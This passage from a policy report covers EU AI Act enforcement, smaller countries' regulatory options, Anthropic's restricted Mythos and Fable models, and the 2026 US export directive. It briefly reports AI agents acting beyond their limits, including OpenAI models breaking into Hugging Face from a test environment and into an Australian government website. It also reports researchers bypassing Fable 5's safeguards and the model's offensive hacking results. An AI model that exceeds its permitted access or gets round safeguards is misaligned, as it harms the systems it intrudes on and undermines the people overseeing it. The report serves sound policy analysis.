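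Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office may next evaluate the model itself if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. It must first consult the AI Board, where each member state has a representative. A warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt an evaluation.

The Act mentions access through APIs and to source code, and leaves the details to later rules, which arrived in July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Testers may get every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation,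 and the Commission can make the developer turn off logging so that it can't see what the testers try. These formal powers go well beyond the access that developers have usually given outside testers voluntarily.

The Commission may hire independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It has to check whether they share owners, managers or staff with the developer, and whether they had contracts with it or any other developer in the previous twelve months. This rule guards against conflicts of interest, but it will be awkward in practice because many of the best evaluators earn part of their income from developers.

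The Act gives the Commission much less access to people and premises. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its testing and safeguards, but Articles 91 to 93 contain no power to enter an office or question an engineer. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments from July 2026, gave the AI Office such powers over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and over AI systems that are part of very large online platforms. Inspectors can enter premises, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff to explain documents, but only in the EU, so these powers do not extend to engineers in San Francisco.

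If the European Commission finds a problem, Article 93 of the AI Act allows it to request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can offer commitments, which the Commission may then make binding. In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The July rules let it keep a model off the market on the basis of an apparent infringement if waiting would risk serious damage to health, safety or another protected public interest.

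Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking its duties, ignoring an information request, refusing access to a model or failing to carry out a corrective measure. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Collecting the fine is easier than in the water-company example because courts in every member state will enforce a Commission fine against the developer's European assets.

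The law is probably weakest when the Commission needs access to the weights of a model that another government wants to control. If the United States requires a licence before any foreigner may use a model, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, the developer might be unable to meet both US and EU requirements. The Commission could still fine the developer or take the model off the European market, but neither would let it evaluate the model.

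### What a small member state can request

National regulators have none of these powers. *Article 88*, as published by activeMind.legal, reserves supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission. A national authority may ask the Commission to use its powers where that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. The article sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't oblige the Commission to agree.

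Suppose the water company were in a member state of five million people. The national authority could examine the customer-service agent, because the water company built it on somebody else's model. It could then send the European Commission a request under Article 88 to find out whether the model had leaked data elsewhere. The water company could also complain directly to the Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to businesses that have built a system on a model and believe its developer has broken the rules. The national data-protection authority could investigate the leaked records under a different law without going through the AI Office.

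National authorities have a faster route for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. If an authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, Article 75(3) gives the AI Office 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. An agent that answers customers' e-mails is unlikely to count as high-risk. Authorities will also make little use of this route at first, since the same amendments postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

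If the developer had sold the agent as its own product, the AI Office would have sole responsibility for it. The national authority could submit a reasoned request setting out the facts and the suspected infringement. The AI Office would have four months to decide whether to act, and would have to give reasons if it declined. It would report major developments to the national authority but withhold confidential information. Four months is a long time if the agent is still sending out customer records, although the national authority can deal with the water company in the meantime.

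Still, a small member state gets more from this arrangement than it could negotiate alone. Its request goes to an institution that can demand the model's weights and fine the developer $1.5 billion. The state also has a seat on the AI Board, which the AI Office consults before an evaluation. The AI Office can appoint experts from national authorities to help it supervise AI systems, so a government with two or three good engineers could lend them to a case that affects its country.

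Norway and Iceland are in a weaker position. They belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends most single-market law to them and Liechtenstein. The AI Act is labelled "text with EEA relevance", but it becomes law in these three countries only after a joint committee of the EU and the three countries adds it to the EEA agreement and the countries give it effect at home. Norway's government consulted on a draft law in 2025 and aimed to have it in force in the second half of 2026. Until both steps are complete, a Norwegian or Icelandic regulator has no right to call on the Commission under Article 88. Norwegians and Icelanders may benefit anyway, because a developer that fixes a model for the EU has little reason to keep a worse version for their countries.

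### Models that stay inside the company or go only to partners abroad

A developer can use a powerful model for months before the public sees it. Whether the Act covers the model in that period depends on who uses it and where.

Supplying a model to even one organisation in the EU very probably counts as placing it on the market. The Act's definition covers any supply for use in the EU in the course of business, paid or free, and sets no minimum number of customers. The Act therefore still applies to a trusted-access programme, in which a developer releases a model only to organisations it has approved, if one of those organisations is, for example, a bank in Frankfurt. If all of them are outside the EU, the developer hasn't supplied the EU market. Europe's exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos Preview made this a practical problem in 2026.

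The developer's own use of a model is a more difficult case. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) draws on Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. A model can count as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

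The Act probably doesn't cover every frontier model in internal use, because its definition of "putting into service" refers to use in the EU. A coding agent that engineers use in a Paris office could well fall under the Act, but the same agent used in San Francisco probably doesn't. Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and a developer could describe much of its internal use as testing.

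The European Commission takes a broad view of its reach. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, Arab 48 reported in October 2026. In its advice on the new powers, the Commission says developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model and discuss its risks before release. This works for models a company plans to sell in Europe, but it gives the Commission no clear authority over those the company plans to keep at home.

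Critics of release-based rules think the rules start too late. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, warned that companies might use their most advanced systems internally, including to speed up AI research, without outsiders knowing the risks. OpenAI's models later broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and the victim could just as easily have been a European company. Such a test can harm people in the EU even if the model is not on sale there.

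The critics are right about the risk, but the EU may not be able to solve it by widening the definition. To enforce a rule on models that never enter Europe, it would have to act against research in another country, with no sales of the model to suspend. The Commission has more influence over a developer that also sells older models in Europe, and it can ask such a company how it controls its internal testing. That is a reasonable use of the existing rules if the company relies on the same controls for the models it sells.

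### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission started gently, with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which developers explained how they assess and reduce risks. It held these before August and said they would remain its first tool of choice. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement on 2 August without naming a company under investigation.

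The first formal information requests followed later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. The first covered model security, independent external evaluations and post-release monitoring. Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that it went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

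Accounts of the requests differ. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm is the EU representative for several developers, so his date is probably better for the first letters. Arab 48 reports that more than 30 companies were questioned about safety and security measures, whereas Mondaq reports that figure for questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq's account is more specific, and if it is right, the number of companies questioned about safety isn't public.

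The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could easily mislead a developer. Under the new rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, although any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91 has no such exception for models, so a developer that ignored its letter would risk a fine.

The Commission's tone hardened in September after more reports of OpenAI's agents acting outside their limits. At a press briefing on 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (roughly "EU threatens AI providers with model recall"), notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. etailment's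 *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission was also building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. Availability there may determine whether the Act applies to an incident during internal testing.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It hadn't named them, and a request for information doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. By 2 December, when Mätzler's article appeared, the AI Office had also set up a whistleblower tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. No fine, recall or compulsory model evaluation appears to have become public by then. The Commission has therefore shown that it can get answers from developers in the United States and China, but it hasn't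 yet tested its stronger powers against a developer that refuses.

Staffing is one reason to expect slow progress. In July the AI Office had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to Soares. The Commission has proposed adding another 38 employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain called the planned resources inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' safety practices, wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Writing to 30 companies about training data need not conflict with that advice, since a standard letter takes much less work than an evaluation.

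The Commission also faces American pressure. When it announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a separate law on digital markets, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious retaliation. Under the AI law, the largest possible fine for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion would be considerably higher than Google's. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. By December, most of that period had passed without a public decision against anyone.

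### What regulation has cost in access

Developers can respond to a strict law by releasing their models late or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, measured how often this has happened. The researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They compared release dates in the EU and Britain with those in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

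Developers delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in Britain (about 26). The report's total of 68 cases evidently counts a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

Data-protection law was the main obstacle, especially where companies wanted to train on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more problems than text models. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data-protection laws, so wording alone can't explain the gap between 11% and 7%. The researchers think that EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. This suggests that a government can keep the rule and still reduce delays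 by giving clear answers early.

The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model. Britain never waited for the model that ranked highest on a combined index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus. European software developers could still use the model through the API from the first day. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than any other company in the study. Across all four companies, delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026 no public release came late to either market.

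The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a model. That is encouraging, but the Act's rules for models had applied for only ten of the roughly 95 months in the sample, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The causes of delays are also uncertain, because a company that isn't ready to launch in Europe may prefer to blame regulation, and public statements don't always reveal the real reason. The figures suggest that under earlier EU rules, a market of this size lost some time and some features but kept nearly all of the leading models. They provide little evidence about what would happen to a market a hundredth as large.

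### Whether smaller markets can copy the law

South Korea has tried a lighter approach. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and requires large foreign AI companies without an office in the country to appoint a domestic representative. The rule applies to companies with worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million), AI revenue in South Korea of at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million), or a million daily users there. According to the government, OpenAI and Google met the criteria when the law took effect. The representative reports to the science ministry on the company's safety measures, and the company is liable if the representative breaks the rules.

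The law also sets a safety threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's. Developers of models above it must identify and reduce risks over the model's life and have a system for handling incidents. The ministry can request documents, inspect companies and order them to stop or correct violations. But the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion is 75,000 times higher.

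Most of South Korea's thresholds would work in the invented country of five million people. The developer there earns $150 million locally and $50 billion worldwide, so it easily meets both revenue thresholds. The threshold of a million daily users would need to be lower, because a million people is a fifth of the country's population but only about one in 50 South Koreans. The developer would probably accept the duty, since paying a local firm to receive letters costs almost nothing compared with $150 million in sales.

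Vietnam, which has a smaller economy than South Korea but about twice as many people, has taken a similar approach. Its parliament passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026 and requires foreign suppliers of high-risk AI systems to have a contact point in the country. If a system needs certification before use, the supplier must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. The rule depends on how people use a system, so it might cover a foreign tool for medical diagnosis but not the general-purpose model it runs on. A Vietnamese official investigating such a tool would have a local person to question, but that person might know very little about the model.

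The EU's fines are the hardest part of its law to copy. If the invented country adopted the 3% rule, it could in theory fine the developer $1.5 billion, which is ten years of the developer's local revenue. The developer would do better to leave without paying. A fine of 3% of local revenue would be only $4.5 million. The country could plausibly collect that from what local customers owe the developer, but the developer might choose to pay it and keep its records private. If the EU provided a fifth of the developer's revenue, or $10 billion a year, the $1.5 billion fine would be less than two months of European sales, which would be painful but much cheaper than leaving.

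A small country has a better chance of getting documents that already exist. Once a developer has written a Model Report for the EU, sending a copy elsewhere takes little work, and the developer's main objection will be the risk of a leak. A law could require any developer that supplies the country to hand over, under strict confidentiality, the safety documents it has given the EU. The regulator would still need staff who could read them. The developer could also refuse, and a country of five million acting alone would then have to decide whether to impose a ban over a missing report. Several countries that set the same condition together could threaten the developer with a greater loss of sales.

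## April to July 2026: restricted models and United States export controls

A government can threaten a developer with lost sales only if the developer wants to sell in that country. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to offer to the public anywhere, and gave about 50 organisations access. A national ban would therefore have cost the company almost nothing. Anthropic chose the recipients at first, but by the summer the US government had a say in the choice. For 18 days in June, the government barred all foreigners from using the company's two newest models.

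### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic withheld the model because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of a machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

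Such a tool is as useful to attackers as to the people who repair software. Anthropic therefore set up Project Glasswing, a trusted-access programme for organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar models. The launch list included 11 organisations besides Anthropic, all of them American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name. It promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

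No regulator or government testing body is on the launch list. Anthropic had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials and offered to help American authorities at every level assess the risks. It also wrote that governments worldwide had an essential role in defending software, but it did not say how a foreign government could apply for access.

### What UK AISI learned by testing it

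Britain didn't need one, because its AI Security Institute already had a working relationship with the company. The institute published its results the following week in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The evaluation began with exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the expert-level exercises, none of which any model had completed before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

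The institute then ran the model on the simulated company network that it later used to test Kimi K3. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete all 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result reveals little about whether it can attack industrial machinery. In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

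These networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them, they lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

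Even this limited conclusion was valuable, because a developer gains publicity by calling its own model dangerous. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes the sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that GPT-5.5's launch caused no catastrophe. UK AISI could compare the two models itself, and found in May that the newer version of Mythos did better than GPT-5.5. Other governments could read its findings, but they couldn't ask it to test whether Mythos could break into their own systems, such as those of their tax offices.

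### Europe's weeks of talks

The rest of Europe had much less access to Mythos. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in April, and only Germany's agency, the BSI, confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The BSI had gained some insight into how the model worked but had not been able to test it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, declined to comment. The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but Politico got no answer when it asked whether those conversations covered Mythos. Since Anthropic hadn't placed the model on the EU market, the office could require little of the company under the AI Act.

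By 11 May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described the meetings as good exchanges that had not reached the stage where he could speculate about access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. When a journalist asked him whether the Commission had requested the model, he avoided the question. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the Commission had been trying to get the model for weeks.

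OpenAI had offered the Commission GPT-5.5 Cyber, its own model for security work. Accounts differ on how far this had got. Schaefer writes that OpenAI was already sharing the model with the AI Office, businesses and governments, and that its engineers were giving briefings. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, cites a Politico report of 11 May that the two sides were still talking. The Decoder reports that the Commission hadn't yet decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or its technology department would receive the model. The Commission can hardly have been testing the model before choosing who would test it, so OpenAI had probably only made a firm offer. The offer also suited OpenAI commercially, since it made a rival look uncooperative.

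Members of the European Parliament were angry. When the internal-market committee asked Anthropic's head of public policy to testify, the company sent someone else. IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* quotes the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak, who concluded from the hearing that Anthropic "doesn't care about Europe".

Financial authorities were worried because JPMorganChase could use Mythos Preview to search its own systems for flaws, but the banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises could not. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official whom Schaefer interviewed, feared cascading failures because European banks are closely connected and still rely on ageing software. The ECB called euro-area banks together to discuss the danger, and the euro area's finance ministers demanded access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving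 the EU access to Mythos* (2026). By then some British financial institutions had access to the model. BNP Paribas, a large French bank, expanded its partnership with Mistral to prepare for attacks of this kind, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

### How the group of users grew

In April, Anthropic planned to raise the number of organisations with access to Mythos from about 50 to 120, but the White House objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic denied that capacity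 was a constraint and said it was still discussing new participants with the government.

The same administration was seeking more access to the model for itself. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) describes a meeting at the White House on 17 April with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials were drafting guidance to let federal agencies use Mythos despite that label. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American ones, already had access.

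On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a large expansion to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. They included suppliers of power, water, health care and communications, and Anthropic estimated that a successful attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This test favours suppliers to large populations, so a water company in a country of five million would fail it unless its software came from a vendor with customers elsewhere.

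Anthropic did not name the organisations or the countries, so an official in Ottawa, New Delhi or Singapore could not learn from the announcement whether any local bank or utility was taking part. In its two Glasswing announcements, the company named no public authority outside the United States as a recipient. Anthropic said it intended to extend the programme's geographical reach much further.

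ENISA received its offer on the weekend before the expansion, after Commission officials had flown to San Francisco to press their case. The Next Web's headline presented this as the end of the standoff, but the article quoted an ENISA spokesperson as saying that "the conditions are still being agreed". The two sides had not disclosed what they disagreed about.

The Decoder blames the long wait on Europe's lack of a technical counterpart. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, while the AI Office was struggling to hire. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, similarly called the AI Office "an unknown quantity". Louise Marie Hurel writes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator.

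All of these probably played a part, but they don't explain the timing. Between late April and the end of May, Anthropic and the US government settled who could join the programme, while European agencies can't have become much more competent. The White House's objection therefore probably caused much of the delay, though neither side has said so.

### The US government's first claim

The US government was also arranging to see new models before anyone else. On 5 May CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of participating developers to five. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic dated from August 2024 and had been renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

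According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI, which is part of NIST, versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Staff from across the government can take part in the testing, some of which can be classified. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Like UK AISI, it depends on voluntary agreements, but a developer has more to lose by refusing its own government than by refusing a foreign one.

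An executive order on 2 June extended the arrangement. Donald Trump had been due to sign a version on 21 May, but the White House postponed the ceremony over concerns about American competitiveness. The final text shortened the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full order. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to set up a process with these steps:

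1. The agencies develop a classified set of hacking tests and decide how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA makes the decision.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together select the partners that will receive the model early.

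If a developer planned to give such a model to its trusted partners on 1 October, the US government could start testing it on 1 September. The order doesn't mention foreign governments, so a British or Japanese testing institute would presumably count as a trusted partner at best. It might get the model up to 30 days after the US government, and only if it were on a list that US officials helped to draw up. Other countries also couldn't work out which models would go through this process, because the threshold is classified.

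Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using the process as a basis for compulsory licensing. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, nevertheless describes the arrangement as voluntary only "in form", given the institutions it creates. Developers that hope for federal contracts have good reason to take part, and events ten days later gave them another reason.

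### The export directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

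American export law made this possible because it treats the transfer of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if it happens in California. Access to Fable 5 therefore depended on citizenship, so a French engineer in Chicago lost it while an American in Paris kept it. The wording also covered the non-American staff of UK AISI, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

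Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running throughout. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A billing address does not establish a customer's nationality, and business accounts make the check even harder. For example, Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries, and only the employer knows who they are. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they needed their own controls on users' nationality.

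The government gave no details of its concern in the letter. By Anthropic's account, officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic repeated the tests on other models. Less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that if withdrawing a product over such a narrow bypass became the general standard, no developer could release new models.

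Most of the public evidence about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which wanted the ban lifted. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) mentions reports that other companies besides Amazon had warned the government. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* also describes the cause as contested. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted a request to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. If the government had stronger evidence than the Amazon report, it has not published it.

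### How the ban ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that detects a particular kind of request, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and CyberScoop expects it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work.

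American organisations regained access first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US companies and federal agencies, more than 100 of them by Bove's count. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The controls had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

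Foreign users had less certain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government about access for its other American and international partners. The legal requirement had ended by then, but US officials still had a say in which foreigners could use the model.

In return, Anthropic promised to give US agencies earlier access to models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. It made no matching promise to any other government, though it hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, the US government had also put pressure on OpenAI, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

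Allied governments had little influence over these events. European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other company heads at the G7 summit in Évian while the ban was in force. According to RUSI's commentary, they did not discuss the directive, and nothing conclusive came of the meeting.

### Access for testing, defence and commerce

Much of the European argument treated access to Mythos as one thing that a country either had or lacked. RUSI separates access for governments, for independent evaluators and for the defenders who repair software. For a regulator it is more useful to sort access by what the recipient does with the model:

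| Purpose | What the recipient does | Who had this access, April to July 2026 | What it doesn't provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measures the model's abilities and how well its safeguards hold | UK AISI and CAISI | Repairs to anyone's software |
| Defence | Searches its own systems for flaws and fixes them | Glasswing participants | An independent judgement of the model |
| Commerce | Uses the model for everyday work | The public, through Fable 5, from 9 to 12 June and again from 1 July | A view of the model without its safeguards |

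ENISA was offered access through Project Glasswing, which is meant for defence. This access would help the agency find weaknesses in European systems, but the AI Office, not ENISA, supervises model developers. For that work, the AI Office needs a version it can test as it likes and permission to act on the results. A government could therefore be admitted to Glasswing and still be unable to answer the questions in the water-company example.

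A bank with defensive access, by contrast, can repair its own software without judging whether Anthropic should have built the model. For a small country with few specialists, repairing software may be the more urgent need, and it doesn't always require access to a model. If Glasswing participants find a flaw in software that Iceland's hospitals use, the hospitals need a warning and a repair. Anthropic promised to publish what it could within 90 days and to disclose details of flaws after they were fixed. Sharing details of an unrepaired flaw more widely would be risky, because an attacker may need only the description to exploit it.

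### Whether restriction protected other countries

The arguments for limiting access to a small group of users concern leaks and time. Politico asked the Commission how it would keep OpenAI's model secure, and Regnier said only that the Commission would take precautions where needed. The risk of a leak is limited, however, because Glasswing participants use the model through Anthropic's own service or a large American cloud provider and never receive the weights. An intruder at ENISA could steal the agency's login or its list of flaws, and Anthropic could then close the account.

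The argument that restriction gives maintainers time to repair software is stronger. Participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and Anthropic wrote that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck. It expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. If so, restriction gave the maintainers of important software a head start of several months, and other countries shared in the benefit, because a Kenyan hospital can install the same Linux update as an American one.

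This benefit is limited to software that the participants maintain. Nobody in Glasswing had a reason to examine a ministry's in-house tax system or a regional bank's old code. Patches can also increase the danger for anyone slow to install them, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Countries outside the programme therefore faced many of the same attacks but had no way to find out which of their own systems were most exposed.

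Any head start is also temporary. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that a company's restraint works only until open-weight models catch up, and notes that the best closed model led the best open one by just 3.3% on the Arena Leaderboard. The leaderboard ranks models by which answers users prefer, which is a poor measure of hacking ability. British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July showed a much wider gap, so the restriction probably still gained some time that summer.

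These arguments support the limited release in April much better than the June directive. Withholding a model with few safeguards and proven hacking skills is reasonable. But the directive also covered Fable 5, which was heavily safeguarded. On the public evidence, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from Kimi K2.7, whose weights were already public, so switching off Fable 5 worldwide could not take that ability away from anyone. The April restriction was also flawed, because Anthropic and the White House decided who was trustworthy without publishing criteria that an excluded government could try to meet.

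Commentators drew different lessons for other countries. An IAPP article rejects the idea that Washington had pulled a "kill switch" on Europe, because the order removed two models and left the rest of the service running. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes that the United States can cut off critical technology on its own, so hospitals, banks and power companies need alternatives. Both are right about the facts. The order did limited damage because the models had been on sale for only three days, too short a time for many customers to come to depend on them. If the models had been on sale for a year, the same order would have stopped work in many offices abroad.

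Some governments outside Europe had already begun to hedge against losing access to American models. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and in February Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a regional model. Huawei was marketing the Chinese model DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. RUSI's commentary predicts that restrictions on American models will strengthen this trend. A government that downloads an open-weight model can keep it whatever the US government decides, but it still depends on a foreign company for the next version.

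## June to October 2026: an AI intrusion in Australia and its delayed disclosure

On 18 June 2026, six days into the US ban on foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and reported it in September. Most other countries without a frontier developer would probably have found it harder to get answers, because Australia has capable security agencies and OpenAI does business there.

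### What the agent opened

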